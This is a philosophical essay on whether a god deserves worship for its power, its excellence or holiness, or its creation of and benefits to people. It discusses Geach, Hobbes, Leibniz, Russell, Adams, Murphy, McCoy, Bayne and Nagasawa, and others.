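In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire for human beings against the will of Zeus, the king of the gods. Geach says this defiance was not insane, because Zeus had not made Prometheus and had only limited power over him. His remark implies that a being nobody can sanely defy must have made us and must have unlimited power over us.

Unlimited power makes defiance hopeless, and having made the defier matters only if it brings such power with it. Suppose that Zeus had made Prometheus and then lost control of him. Defiance would be as reasonable as it was in the myth. It would be hopeless if Zeus could do absolutely anything to Prometheus, even if Zeus had not made him.

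Geach probably thinks that God's power is a ground for worship. He cites the Babylonian king Nebuchadnezzar, who learned that only God's favour kept him sane long enough to finish a blasphemous sentence. A creature that depends on its maker at every moment needs him even for the strength to defy him, so it is in a weaker position than someone who merely faces a stronger opponent. One might also think that a creature owes its maker gratitude, but that would be a different ground, and Geach agrees with Hobbes that gratitude without fear of irresistible power would not be enough for unreserved obedience.

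### Leibniz on empty praise

As a young man, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz agreed with Hobbes that omnipotence gives God a right to everything. By 1686 he had changed his mind. His *Discourse on Metaphysics* attacks the view that God's works are good only because God made them. If that were true, Leibniz asks, why praise God for what he has done, when he would deserve just as much praise for doing the opposite? God would be left with only "a certain despotic power". Leibniz adds that all praise needs a reason, so God would not deserve praise for choosing one thing over another without any reason to prefer it.

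Leibniz rejects the idea, which he associates with Descartes, that God's will creates the standards of goodness. He objects that God would then be equally praiseworthy for doing the opposite of what he did. The objection also applies to worship grounded in power. A being that can do anything has the same power whether it saves a city or drowns it, so people who praised it for its power alone would have to praise it equally in both cases.

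Hobbes can answer that worshippers praise God's goodness and magnify his power, which are separate acts. Someone can marvel at a weightlifter's strength without caring what he lifts, so it may not matter that God's power would be equally great if he used it differently. Leibniz cannot dismiss this entirely, because he counts power as one of God's perfections. But marvelling at an ability is very different from revering the one who has it. Hobbes also answers that praise is not meant to describe God, but this makes Leibniz's objection harder to meet. If "good" expresses only how much the speaker admires God, we still need to know what she admires him for, and only his power is left.

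The objection has less force against Geach, because he doesn't think that God's will creates the standards of goodness. People can know that lying is bad before they consult any revelation, so they can reject a god who lies. Geach could therefore agree with Leibniz that God deserves praise for his goodness and still insist that God's power makes disobedience pointless, but his view would then no longer be power-worship.

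Leibniz returned to the subject in *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice*, an unfinished essay from about 1702–3. He argues that if the devil, a very powerful and harmful intelligent being, were master of the world, he would still be evil, even if people had to honour him. Some peoples honour imaginary gods of this kind in the hope that they will do less harm. Leibniz thinks Hobbes confuses what a being can do with what it ought to do. He compares two tyrants of Sicily, a father and son both named Dionysius. The father was crueller but stayed in power, while the son lost his throne and became a schoolmaster in Corinth. Leibniz argues that nobody would call the father's actions more just because he got away with them.

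Blank (2006), in *Leibniz on Justice as a Common Concept*, finds Leibniz's remarks about the devil unconvincing and gives more weight to an argument about meaning. If justice were only doing what one wills, calling God just would add nothing to saying that he acts. Will would also replace reason, which is what people ordinarily mean by tyranny. This may be the better argument about justice, but the devil is the more useful example for worship because he receives every outward honour without deserving any.

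Some of Leibniz's other arguments are weaker. For example, he says that if power made its possessor just, powerful people would be just in proportion to their power, which experience refutes. But Hobbes had said in a dispute with the bishop John Bramhall that only irresistible power justifies what its possessor does. Hobbes's argument about natural right gives him a reason to draw the line there, since someone whom nobody can resist never has a reason to give up his right to rule, while anyone else may. This explains why God's freedom to act might differ in kind from a king's, but not why God's worth would.

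Leibniz also jokes that, on Hobbes's view, the state decides which religion is true. The emperor Claudius reportedly issued an edict permitting farting and belching. Leibniz says that if Claudius had also recognised Crepitus, whose name is Latin for the sound of a fart, as a god, Crepitus would have been a true god and worthy of worship. This is unfair to Hobbes, who says that "God" means the cause of the world, and that no human power can turn a naturally disrespectful act into worship.

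### Does worshipping power make people servile?

In "A Free Man's Worship" (1903), Bertrand Russell described an early kind of religion whose followers respect nothing more than power and bow down to their gods without asking whether the gods deserve it. He named it after Moloch, a god to whom people were said to sacrifice children, and compared its followers to a slave who does not dare to think, even privately, that his master deserves no adulation. Russell believed that the universe produced human beings without any purpose and that power is largely bad. He thought people must choose between worshipping force and worshipping goodness, and that they should choose goodness, even though it exists only as a human ideal.

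Bayne and Nagasawa similarly complain that worshipping God for his power or knowledge "seems to smack of fascism". They do not explain the comparison, but presumably they have in mind people who admire a leader because he can crush his opponents. Their considered position is milder. They allow that a being's greater power might make it reasonable to worship the being, but deny that it gives the being a right to demand worship.

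Geach's point about earthly powers answers part of this objection. His believer is less likely than most people to give in to a dictator, because she thinks the dictator cannot hurt her unless God allows it. She will also refuse to lie to save her life. It would be odd to call Eleazar servile toward the king who persecuted him.

The answer works less well for Hobbes. He holds that the state may decide which words and gestures count as honouring God, and that private people must then use them in public worship. He says the biblical saying about obeying God rather than man does not apply in God's natural kingdom, where God rules through reason and power alone. Under such a system, submitting to the supreme power would often also involve submitting to the local sovereign.

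Even Geach's version does not answer Russell's main objection, which is about whom the worshipper respects and why. A person can be brave before every human ruler and still respect God for the wrong reason. Russell's description of the slave is also uncomfortably close to something Geach recommends. Geach distinguishes servile fear, which stops a person from disobeying but leaves her wishing she could get away with it, from a better fear that restrains even the wish. He could reply that his believer has not suppressed the wish but has seen that it is senseless, as someone might stop wishing that two and two made five. That would be better than servility, but a person can give up a hopeless wish without coming to respect whoever made it hopeless.

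### The model of the king

People may think that power calls for reverence partly because they have so often seen subjects kneel to kings. But Adams traces the demand for such deference to kings' vulnerability, which God does not share.

Hobbes had noticed something similar. He says that people want to be worshipped because it makes them look powerful, which makes others readier to obey them and so increases their power. He then says that God "has no ends", but he still keeps courtly behaviour toward God and says that it comes from our duty. Adams's argument damages his position here, because the rules Hobbes takes over developed between weak people and strong but vulnerable ones, and he needs a new reason to apply them to a being who gains nothing from them.

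Someone who thinks power merits reverence could reply that an attitude may fit a being that has no use for it, just as a great pianist who doesn't care about praise is still worth admiring. This is correct. Adams's argument removes one piece of evidence that power merits reverence, but it does not show that the view is false. If deference to kings arose because it served kings, its long history does not suggest that people had discovered something about what power deserves.

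Adams also objects to the social outlook behind the royal model. He thinks theologians who pictured God as the "top dog" assumed that everything should serve those at the top and that those lower down would suffer for it. He sees traces of this even in Leibniz, who thought the beauty of a palace could sometimes rightly outweigh the convenience of some of its servants. Adams argues that an all-powerful and all-knowing God could want something from human beings only because he cares about them. Accordingly, the prophets Amos, Micah and Isaiah say that God prefers justice toward the poor to burnt offerings.

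### The speech from the whirlwind

The Book of Job seems to count against Adams, because there God answers a just complaint by describing his own power. Job is blameless and prosperous. The Satan, a member of the heavenly court, suggests that Job is pious only because God rewards him, and God allows the Satan to test Job. Job loses his wealth, his children and his health. His friends insist that he must have sinned, but he denies it and demands a hearing from God. God finally speaks from a whirlwind. He asks where Job was when God laid the earth's foundations and whether Job can command the stars and the sea, then describes wild animals and two monsters, Behemoth and Leviathan. He never mentions the test or gives a reason for Job's suffering. Job submits, and God then rebukes the friends and gives Job twice what he had before.

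Hobbes reads God's speech to Job as directly confirming his view. He points out that everyone else in the story looks for a justification in what Job has done, whereas God appeals only to his own power. Hobbes's reading has the merit of taking Job's innocence seriously. God approves of Job and condemns the friends for their doctrine that suffering proves guilt, and Hobbes compares this with Jesus's remark that a man's blindness was not due to sin. Russell understood the speech in much the same way and was repelled by it. He complained that God shows off his power and knowledge without any hint of goodness.

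Other readers deny that Job submits to power. Job has already granted in the ninth chapter that God is too strong for anyone to resist, and he complains there that this denies him a fair hearing. If Job learned from God's speech only that God was irresistible, he would learn nothing new, and his change of heart would be hard to understand. Otto argues that Job is inwardly convinced and not merely silenced by superior strength. On Otto's reading, the sheer mystery of a creator who made the ostrich and Behemoth convinces him.

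Another possible reading emphasises how much of the speech concerns the care of things that are useless to human beings. God sends rain to an uninhabited desert and finds food for young ravens. Perhaps Job discovers that the world is good in a way that does not centre on him. Adams (2014), in *Justice, Happiness, and Perfection in Leibniz's City of God*, suggests in another context that some people may find the world marvellous partly because it seems to make no exceptions for us. But he also notes that, for Leibniz, the goodness of the world as a whole would not prove that God was just, because justice concerns how God treats persons. Similarly, a God who feeds the ravens might have made an excellent world and still have wronged Job.

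In his 2025 chapter, Adams describes the God of the whirlwind as unvindictive about Job's complaints. The end of the story partly supports him. God rebukes the friends who defended him and rewards Job, who accused him, whereas an insecure king would have done the reverse. But the new children Job receives do not bring back the ones who died. The speech itself is also less gentle than the ending. God asks whether Job would condemn God to justify himself, and then whether Job has an arm like God's. It is hard to read these questions without seeing some appeal to strength.

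Job's reply does not settle whether reverence toward an overwhelming power is fitting. The King James Bible has him say "I abhor myself, and repent in dust and ashes", but the verb translated as "abhor" has no object in the Hebrew, so translators disagree about what he is rejecting.

The Satan's question gives some reason to prefer readings on which Job responds to more than power. He asks whether Job fears God for nothing, implying that piety with a reward attached proves little. If Job submits at the end only because he cannot win, the Satan was roughly right about him, except that a threat has replaced the reward. If Job submits because he has seen something that deserves reverence, such as holiness, wisdom or a strange sort of goodness, the Satan was wrong, but then the story is not an example of someone rightly worshipping power.

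### Imprudent to defy or fitting to worship?

If Geach's theology is true, his argument shows that nobody can gain anything by defying God, but not that God is worthy of worship. His account of rational answers almost guarantees this result, since he accepts only answers that appeal to what the questioner wants. The demon that offers money for admiration also appeals to what people want. An almighty God differs from the demon in that he can give or withhold everything and nobody can deceive him. These differences make the appeal to people's wants as strong as it can be, but they do not provide a different kind of reason to comply.

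An almighty creator who lied whenever it amused him would meet both of the conditions that made it insane to defy God, so defying him would be just as insane. Yet Geach says that a revelation from a lying deity would be worthless and that any sane and honest person sees that lying is an evil. If so, such a person could not trust this creator's word or think well of his honesty, however certain she was that resistance was useless. Hobbes lists believing and trusting someone among the ways of honouring them, so power alone does not secure all of what he calls honour.

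Geach tells a story that he thinks disposes of this worry. A moral philosopher told him that he was not obliged to obey God unless God was good. Asked what that meant, the philosopher provisionally answered that God was the sort of God he would choose if he could. Geach found this funny, presumably because we don't get to choose God. His story is effective against the view that God's goodness consists in our approval, but not against someone who asks whether God is truthful, as Geach himself would ask about any supposed revelation.

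He might say that a person who inwardly withholds reverence is still defying God, and that God will know. That may be true, but the risk of being found out is the same kind of reason as the demon's bribe. Even if an almighty being made her revere him, whether her reverence was correct would still depend on what he was like. Bayne and Nagasawa see a similar problem in the "big-stick strategy", their name for the claim that people should worship God because he punishes those who do not. They want an account of worship to explain why God is justified in punishing people for refusing, and the punishment itself cannot explain that. They add that authentic worship should not come from self-interest, just as someone who apologises to a friend should want to repair the friendship and not merely to feel better.

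Geach compares refusing to worship with cheating a creditor, but a person can refuse without trying to gain anything. Adams observes that many of the acts people most admire are symbolic acts of opposition to tyranny. He thinks many of them came less from any expectation of success than from a need to express what the person was for and against. A prisoner who refuses to salute the commandant may know that it will change nothing. Someone could likewise obey an almighty tyrant in everything else and refuse only to praise him, as John Stuart Mill said he would refuse even under threat of hell. Geach could call this reckless, but the person refusing is not trying to get away with anything.

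Refusing worship does not require permanent rebellion. Russell admired Prometheus's defiance but thought that constant indignation was still a kind of bondage, because it keeps a person's mind on the thing she hates. Someone could accept that she is helpless before a supreme power and think about it as little as possible.

Acknowledging dependence, like fear and awe, is a part of worship that fits supreme power. If a supremely powerful being exists, people do depend on it, and Hobbes and Geach are right that it would be foolish to pretend otherwise. But people can acknowledge their dependence on a being without regarding it as greater in worth, and neither philosopher gives a reason to regard it that way because of its power alone.

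## Excellence and holiness as grounds of worship

Even if a being's power does not merit reverence, its supreme goodness might. Many theists think that God deserves worship for what he is, regardless of what he has done for anyone. Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, held that people must worship a being of such outstanding value. Bayne and Nagasawa call this the maximal-excellence account. A maximally excellent being has every good-making attribute, such as power, knowledge and goodness, to the highest possible degree. On this account, power is only one of several perfections that make a being worthy of worship.

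If worship is a response to greatness, it is a fitting attitude toward God because he is the greatest being, and it would have been fitting even if he had created nothing.

### Adams on God as the Good

Adams developed an ambitious version of this view in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). The book is about excellence, the kind of goodness that makes something worth loving or admiring for its own sake. A sunset, a mathematical proof and an act of courage can all be excellent, and Adams argues that they share a resemblance to God. In his view, God is the Good itself, the standard for everything else, and finite things are good to the extent that they are like him.

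People can recognise excellence without knowing any of this. Adams compares goodness with water, which people could identify and drink for thousands of years before anyone discovered that it was H2O. The way people use the word "good" determines what role the Good has to fill, and a theologian can then propose something that fills it. Adams counts a likeness to God as a kind of goodness only if it could give God a reason to love the thing. A tyrant resembles God in having power over others, for example, but Adams does not count that likeness as goodness.

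On this view, worship responds to what Adams calls God's "supreme degree of intrinsic excellence" as well as to his gifts. Someone who admires a courageous act is responding to a faint likeness of God, perhaps without knowing it, and when she worships, she responds to God himself. This would explain why worshipping a hero is a mistake, since the worshipper treats the likeness as if it were God.

Bayne and Nagasawa doubt that the view is coherent, because God is a particular being and goodness is a property. Adams can reply that a particular thing can be a standard. For many years a metal bar kept near Paris fixed the length of the metre, and other things were a metre long if they matched it.

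Bayne and Nagasawa also ask why anyone ought to worship Goodness. People should recognise the goodness of good things, but it does not follow that they should worship Goodness itself. The metre bar was the standard of length, for example, but nobody revered it for that. If a being were supremely good just because it was the standard, a cruel being in that position would make cruelty excellent, and Leibniz's complaint about empty praise would apply again. Adams can avoid this by appealing to the role of the Good. Most of what people admire after careful thought has to resemble it, and courage and kindness do not resemble a cruel being. God would then deserve worship for the character that qualifies him to be the standard.

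### Worship as allegiance to the Good

In his 2025 chapter, Adams explains what a person does when she worships such a being. Most of the explanation comes from a sermon he preached a few weeks after two colleagues in his university department died. He asked what people do when they cannot change what they most want to change. He thinks modern ethics largely neglects this question because it concentrates on what people should do and tends to judge actions by their consequences. Most people who lose someone want some ceremony, including many who have no religious beliefs. Adams thinks funerals matter mainly for what they mean, not just for how they make the mourners feel.

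Symbols allow people to take sides on matters they cannot affect. A dog can enjoy gentle treatment and may defend another animal from abuse, but it cannot be in favour of gentleness wherever it occurs. People can, because they have words and gestures to express their support. Adams adds that it is hard to maintain an allegiance without expressing it. Someone who hides her opposition to a persecuting government, perhaps with good reason, may begin to wonder whether she still opposes it or only wishes she did.

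There is also so much good in the world that people are relatively helpless to promote it. On an ordinary day a person works, tries to be kind to a few people and perhaps makes something beautiful, but she never hears about most of the good that others do or could do. She cannot promote all of it, but she can express her support for it. Adams says that believers do this in worship by praising a transcendent Good and by praying for all kinds of people whom they cannot help directly. The Kaddish, the Jewish prayer most closely associated with mourning, contains little about death and is mostly praise for God.

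Adams does not think symbols can replace other kinds of goodness. If someone loudly supports a presidential candidate but gives nothing to the campaign when she could easily afford to, her support is questionable. The worship of someone who neglects the good she could do is questionable in the same way.

This account gives people a reason to worship that does not depend on reward or punishment. But it most directly supports allegiance to goodness, which someone who shared Russell's view could express without addressing anyone. To show that people should worship God, Adams needs the claim from his earlier book that the Good is a being. If he is right about that, his account also explains why a merely very good being, such as an angel, would not be a suitable object of worship, since the worshipper would again be declaring allegiance to only part of what is good.

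### Moral superiors and thresholds

Bayne and Nagasawa object to the claim that God's excellence obliges people to worship him. They think that knowing more or being present in more places doesn't give a being a right to demand worship, any more than being more powerful does. Some theists add that God has more being, or more reality, than created things. Even if this makes sense, Bayne and Nagasawa find it hard to see how it could oblige anyone to worship him.

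*Worship-Worthiness and Absolute Perfection* (McCoy 2019) summarises the philosopher Mark Murphy's argument for a similar conclusion about authority. An almighty being can control the circumstances in which people act, and an all-knowing being is aware of every reason they have. Neither attribute explains how the being could give them a new reason just by commanding something. Murphy thinks moral perfection does not explain this either.

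Moral perfection is still the most plausible source of the duty to worship among these attributes. But most people know someone they consider morally better than themselves, and few think they have a duty to worship her. Perhaps they should acknowledge her superiority and try to be more like her, but that falls short of worship.

To illustrate this objection, suppose that excellence runs from 0 to 100, and that a saint scores 20 and God 100. If the duty to worship were proportional to excellence, people would owe the saint a fifth of the worship they owe God. They do not seem to owe her any, which suggests that excellence does not produce the duty.

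Jeremy Gwiazda (2011), in *Worship and threshold obligations*, replies that the duty may begin only when excellence reaches a certain level, just as someone who earns £9,000 owes nothing under a tax on incomes above £10,000. People would then have no duty to worship the saint at 20 or the angel at 60 on the scale, and only God would be past the threshold. The fact that nobody has to worship a saint would be no evidence about whether anyone has to worship God. Gwiazda allows that the duty can vary in strength above the threshold, as the amount of tax does.

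Gwiazda uses awe to illustrate why worship might have a threshold. Worship involves awe, so if lesser excellence does not call for awe, it cannot call for worship. This can explain why there is no duty to worship a morally admirable neighbour, but it sets the threshold too low. People feel awe at tornadoes and great performances, so an angel would surely inspire it too. Something else would have to explain why the duty begins only with God.

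In a 2012 reply to Gwiazda, John Danaher argued instead that thresholds turn an imperfect obligation, which leaves people some freedom over when and how to fulfil it, into a perfect one, which does not. For example, a person has a general duty to help others but may choose which charity to give to. If a child is drowning in front of her, that same duty requires her to help the child immediately.

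If all thresholds work like this, people can have a strict duty to worship God at 100 only if they have a looser duty to worship lesser beings. Most theists would deny that people have even a loose duty to worship saints, but without one the threshold has no duty to make strict. The tax example does not clearly refute Danaher, because citizens arguably have a standing duty to pay what the law requires, and £10,000 is just the figure the law happens to use.

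Gwiazda's defender might say that the looser duty is a duty of veneration. The Warmkes treat worship as a form of veneration, so people might have a general duty to honour excellence, with some freedom over whom they honour and how. They could fulfil it by remembering a saint and imitating her. With God the duty would become strict and require worship. This fits Danaher's pattern, but the defender still has to explain why the strict duty should require absolute submission and not just more honour.

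Thresholds are less of a problem for the claim that God is worthy of worship than for the claim that worship is a duty. A moth is slightly dangerous because it can damage clothes, but it is not fitting to fear it at all. Fear becomes fitting only at some higher level of danger, and stronger fear fits greater danger. Nobody thinks this requires an earlier, loose duty to fear moths. Worship could likewise fit God without fitting a saint at all, so Danaher could be right about duties even if excellence makes a being worthy of worship.

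Crowe (2007) defended excellence as a ground of worship in a different way. He argued that Bayne and Nagasawa's criticisms failed because they ignored traditional conceptions of God's excellence. In *The grounds of worship again* (2007), Bayne and Nagasawa found his proposals no more persuasive than the accounts they had already rejected.

### Falling just short of perfection

In a later book, Nagasawa argued that setting the threshold for worship at perfection has an absurd consequence. He imagined a being that is all-powerful and perfectly good and knows every truth except one, which may be trivial, such as the number of pebbles on a beach. If only perfection merits worship, this being would become worthy of worship just by learning how many pebbles there are.

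Edward Wierenga replied that a being that knows every truth but one is impossible. Such a being would know that anyone who did not believe the missing truth was mistaken, and that it did not believe that truth itself. It would also know that it had enough evidence for the missing truth. Nobody could know all this and still fail to know that truth. Wierenga concluded that nothing can come close to omniscience without having it, just as no natural number, however large, is close to infinity. If excellence as a whole works like this, the scale of excellence should not stop at 100. Creatures would have finite scores, God's would be infinite, and no creature could get nearer to him by improving.

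McCoy suspects that Wierenga answered the particular example but missed the general point. This seems right, because the same problem arises for goodness. Suppose a being knows everything and can do anything, but lost its temper once, ten thousand years ago. Knowing about the lapse does not remove it. Someone who thinks that only perfection merits worship must say that this one lapse makes the being unworthy of anyone's worship.

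The attributes of a perfect being may also conflict. Wesley Cray argued in 2011 that a being might not be able to be both omniscient and worthy of worship. Bobbitt, in *Experiential Knowledge Without Experience*, quotes Cray's definition, on which an omniscient being has all experiential knowledge as well as all knowledge of facts, so it would know what every experience is like. Cray thinks that no person could have all of this knowledge. One might ask, for example, how a single mind could know from the inside both what it is like to be completely bewildered and what it is like never to have been bewildered.

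This is a problem for worship if only a person can be worthy of it. Bayne and Nagasawa's doubts about worshipping numbers give some support to that view. McCoy also reports the philosopher Nelson Pike's argument that people who worship something treat it as conscious, so worship cannot fit anything that is not conscious.

Bobbitt replies that God could know what an experience is like without having had it, and that God's omniscience includes only the experiential knowledge that makes him greater. The first reply would remove the conflict, but many philosophers doubt that anyone can learn what red looks like without seeing it, and it is unclear whether being almighty would help. The second reply weakens the definition of omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view, on which a perfect being has a "maximally consistent set" of knowledge, power and benevolence.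 Such a being could count as omniscient without knowing every truth, if knowing them all would reduce its power or benevolence.

Nagasawa takes a similar approach to perfection in general. He defines God as the greatest possible being. If nothing could be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good at once, God would have the best possible combination of knowledge, power and goodness, and Nagasawa sees no reason why this would make God less worthy of worship. Brian Leftow, who holds that worship requires absolute perfection, points out that telling a god that it is great but that something greater is possible does not sound like worship. Nagasawa can answer that if perfection is impossible, a worshipper of the greatest possible being never has to say this.

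The greatest possible being might not be worthy of worship. If it were only slightly wiser and kinder than Socrates, it would not be worthy, even though nothing could surpass it. How far a being surpasses its worshippers seems to matter more than whether a greater being is possible.

### Murphy on holiness

Bayne and Nagasawa think the most attractive version of the maximal-excellence account appeals to holiness. They suspect that most theists treat holiness as a basic property, which may require some of God's other attributes, such as moral perfection, but does not consist in them. One objection is that holiness is mysterious, though believers will probably not mind that. They put more weight on the objection that holiness does not seem unique to God. People describe some human beings as holy, and in many traditions the faithful become holy. If holiness obliged people to worship whoever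 had it, they would have to worship these human beings too.

Murphy answers this objection in *Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2021). He begins, as he explains in *Précis of Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2023), with Otto's observation that the holy both attracts people and makes them tremble. He sets aside Otto's speculative history of religion and Otto's claim that holiness is non-rational, and asks when these responses are fitting. On his account, a being is holy if its features make it fitting for others to be overwhelmingly attracted to union with it, and for those whose goodness is limited to keep their distance because they are unfit for that union. Isaiah's cry about his unclean lips illustrates the second response.

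Murphy holds that only God is holy in the primary sense and that everything else gets its holiness from him. He uses Aristotle's example of health. A living thing is healthy in the central sense, and people call a diet healthy because it produces health, or an appearance healthy because it is a sign of health. Similarly, an object is holy in a derivative sense if intimate unity with it counts as intimate unity with God. A believer might long to touch an altar and also think that she should not touch it until she has prepared herself. But the altar's derivative holiness does not by itself require anyone to worship it.

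This is a good answer to the objection about sharing, but it changes what holiness can explain. A bull merits fear because it can gore people; to call it fearsome is just to say that it merits fear. Likewise, if holiness is having features that merit attraction and distance, those features must explain why the responses fit. Murphy argues that, at least where holiness is unqualified, the features must either amount to absolute perfection or entail it, so his account of holiness leads back to excellence.

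Murphy's definition does not mention worship either. Someone might long for union with a being and feel unfit for that union without praising the being or submitting to it. The definition does exclude alluring monsters, while Otto's description of fascination does not. Parker explains in *Review of Divine Holiness & Divine Action* that Murphy understands the desirability of the holy in terms of what is good for the person who desires it. A monster that ate the people it attracted would not be holy in this sense.

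Murphy denies that holiness is moral perfection. He thinks God's holiness gives God reasons to keep his distance from imperfect creatures, though God may choose to love them. Yadav (2023), in *All Shall Love Me and Despair! Murphy on Divine Holiness*, describes Murphy's God as inclined by default to withdraw from creatures and not to seek their welfare. *Wholly Good, Holy God* (2023) accepts that holiness is crucial but combines it with perfect moral goodness and lovingkindness.

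### How large a gap?

Murphy argues from holiness to perfection through what he calls a value gap. He holds that union with a being can be both overwhelmingly desirable and unfitting for others only if the being is far better than they are. McCoy applies a similar condition to worship, on which a being is worthy of someone's worship if its value is so much greater than hers that she is almost nothing in comparison. He takes the idea from an earlier book by Murphy but sets the minimum below perfection, at least for the sake of argument. Above that minimum, worthiness increases with value and is highest in an absolutely perfect being.

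Suppose that, on the original scale, worship is fitting when a being is at least 60 points above the worshipper. An ordinary person at 10 could then fittingly worship any being at 70 or more, and the being that once lost its temper would easily qualify. A being would not need to be perfect for worship to be fitting, though perfection would be better.

The pebble problem seems to return at 70. If a being at 69.9 learns one more fact, it may suddenly become worthy of worship. McCoy replies that the boundary may be vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but a man with no hair is certainly bald. McCoy also suggests that value may rise in large steps, so that the difference at the boundary is never trivial. The comparison with baldness is more convincing, because nothing in the pebble example suggests that value rises in large steps.

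Another problem is that worthiness now depends on who else exists. McCoy imagines a being just great enough for human beings to worship, and then supposes that Superman is born. If Superman scores 30, he can fittingly worship only beings at 90 or more, so a being at 75 would be worthy of everyone else's worship but not of his. McCoy says that a barely worthy being has a fragile status, while a supremely worthy being is worthy of worship by every other being capable of it, whatever else might exist.

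A gap of fixed size cannot guarantee this on a finite scale. The angel at 60 is only 40 points below God, so the angel could not fittingly worship him. Yet in Isaiah's vision the seraphim praise God as holy, and most theists think angels should worship God. McCoy suggests that if a supremely worthy being exists, its existence may limit how great anything else can be. Murphy goes further, arguing that if God is necessarily holy, his value must be infinite and unqualified, because otherwise there could be creatures close enough to him in value for close union with him to be fitting. This is the best argument for requiring perfection, but it supports requiring it only of a being that every possible creature should worship, and it leaves open whether a lesser being could be worthy of human worship.

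McCoy thinks human beings would not deserve worship even from creatures far below them, because a worshipper needs an intellect and a will, and he finds it hard to imagine a creature that has both and is so inferior to us. The example of small children gives his view some support, since they know and can do far less than adults, but nobody thinks they should worship their parents. It is less clear that the same holds for every possible creature.

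Murphy would probably reject the scale, which gives human beings 10 points and God 100 points of the same thing. Murphy has argued that no creature has intrinsic value, the value something has in itself. Adams's view shows how someone might reach this conclusion. If a person's excellence consists in resembling God, it seems to depend on her relation to him. On Murphy's view, the gap between God and creatures would be a difference in kind, and the moral-superior objection would lose its force because the saint and God would not be on the same scale.

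*Worship, Excellence, and Intrinsic Value* (2025) answers Murphy's arguments and defends the more familiar view that the core experience of worship is a fitting response to God's excellence. This response is roughly like fitting responses to other excellent things, and in worship, as in many of these cases, people track intrinsic value. The view makes it easier to see how people could recognise what deserves worship, because they already admire courage and beauty. But it also brings back the question of why worship fits God and only admiration fits a saint. Defenders of the view can appeal to a threshold, as Gwiazda does, or to the size of the gap between God's excellence and a saint's.

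### A second perfect being

However much a being surpasses humans in excellence, it might not be the only one that does. Bayne and Nagasawa imagine a world with two beings, God and God*, each with every property that makes up maximal excellence. If those properties oblige people to worship whoever has them, people would have to worship both, and God and God* would have to worship each other. Many theists would reject these results because they believe only God should be worshipped.

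Many theists would say that there cannot be two maximally excellent beings. One familiar argument is that if God wills that a stone move and a second such being, God*, wills that it stay still, one of them must fail, and the one that fails is not almighty. Bayne and Nagasawa see no contradiction in the idea of two such beings, but they admit that they may have missed one. They also suggest that being the ground of every other being might be part of maximal excellence, in which case only one being could be maximally excellent.

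They ask theists to suppose that God* existed, even if that is impossible, and to say whether people would have to worship him. Gwiazda doesn't know how to reason about such a case. He compares it with asking whether it would be rational to trade two doughnuts and two doughnuts for five if two and two made both four and five. This objection may be too quick, because people can sensibly say that a mathematician who squared the circle with ruler and compass would be famous, although nobody can do it. To reason about an impossible case, they need some idea of which facts would stay the same, and here the relevant fact is clearly that God* is just as excellent as God.

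Someone who grounds worship in excellence should therefore accept that God* would be worthy of worship. Bayne and Nagasawa mention this option, on which the claim that only God should be worshipped holds only in worlds where he is the only maximally excellent being. This is what one would expect if worship is a fitting response to excellence.

The defender can deny that God and God* should worship each other by holding that worship requires a large gap in value and so cannot fit between equals. Murphy defines a supremely worthy being as one that every other agent capable of worship could fittingly worship. On this view, God* could not fittingly worship God, so neither of them would be supremely worthy. There can therefore be at most one supremely worthy being, but it does not follow that human beings should refuse to worship God*.

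Some believers would still refuse to worship God*. They cannot be responding only to God's excellence, because God* is equally excellent. They might say that God made them and God* did not.

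## Creation and benefit as grounds of worship

A believer who worships the God who made her, but refuses to worship an equally excellent being who did not make her, may be expressing gratitude. A patient owes thanks to the surgeon who saved her, not to every equally skilled surgeon. If worship is partly a form of gratitude, a being can deserve it from those it has helped without deserving it from everyone. Geach also thought it mattered that God made us, but mainly because a creature is helpless against its maker, whereas most theists who appeal to creation regard it as a favour.

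### Swinburne's argument from courtesy

In a passage from *Faith and Reason* (1981) that Bayne and Nagasawa quote, Swinburne argues that people ought to acknowledge those they come into contact with, and that this surely becomes a duty when the others are their benefactors. How we acknowledge someone, for example by smiling or shaking hands, reflects what sort of individual he is and how he is related to us. Swinburne concludes that because God is the source of all being, worship is the only appropriate way to acknowledge him.

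The argument appeals both to what God is and to what he has done for us. Harris (2022), in *What is the Best Jewish Account of the Grounds of Worship*, finds the appeal to benefits in the tenth-century rabbi Saadia Gaon, who held that life itself is a kindness from God and that reason requires people to repay a favour with a reward or with thanks. Robert Adams observed in 1972 that worshippers thank God for their existence "as for an undeserved personal favor" and do not normally praise him for his good judgment in creating them.

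Swinburne's conclusion goes further than his premises. They suggest that if God exists and has given people everything they have, people should acknowledge him in some exceptional way. Swinburne needs another reason to think that this acknowledgment should be worship, which involves submission, rather than just exceptionally deep thanks.

### Creatures God did not make

If God deserved worship only for creating people, a being he had not created would have no duty to worship him. Bayne and Nagasawa think most theists would reject this result, because theists presumably believe that any being capable of worship ought to worship God. A theist might reply that nothing could exist without depending on God. But some theists believe that God did not create numbers and propositions, and they have to explain why there could not also be an uncreated mind. Even if an uncreated mind is impossible, we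 can ask whether it would have a duty to worship God if it existed, and anyone who says yes believes that worship has some ground other than creation.

This objection works only against the claim that creation is the sole ground of worship. A theist could say that an uncreated mind should worship God for his excellence but would have less to thank him for. Bayne and Nagasawa doubt that excellence and creation can support each other as grounds. If God is already maximally excellent, they argue, creating us adds nothing to his perfection, so it is hard to see why a perfect creator should deserve worship if a perfect being who created nothing would not. But a favour can matter without making the benefactor more excellent. The surgeon would have been just as good if she had operated on someone else, but the patient would then have owed her nothing.

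### Is existence a benefit?

People have reason to be grateful for their creation only if it benefited them. Arguably, an act benefits someone only if it leaves her better off than she was, or than she would otherwise have been. Before God created a person, there was nobody to make better off, and if he had not created her, she would not have been worse off, because she would never have existed. Harris adds the philosopher David Heyd's point that non-existence has no value, rather than a value we cannot measure, because nobody is ever in that condition.

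Bayne and Nagasawa also argue that someone who really believed that existence is a benefit would have a reason to create as many people as possible, which most of us would find odd, if not perverse. They admit that these arguments are not decisive. It seems possible to harm a child by conceiving her when she is certain to live in agony, and if creating someone can harm her, presumably it can also benefit her.

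A theist does not have to settle whether being created benefits people, because God is supposed to keep them in existence as well as create them. A doctor who saves a patient's life benefits her, since a longer life can be better for her than a shorter one. If God sustains people at every moment, he always benefits them in a similar way. Some philosophers argue similarly about parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* explains that those who deny that children owe their parents thanks for conceiving them can still hold that they owe thanks for what their parents did afterwards.

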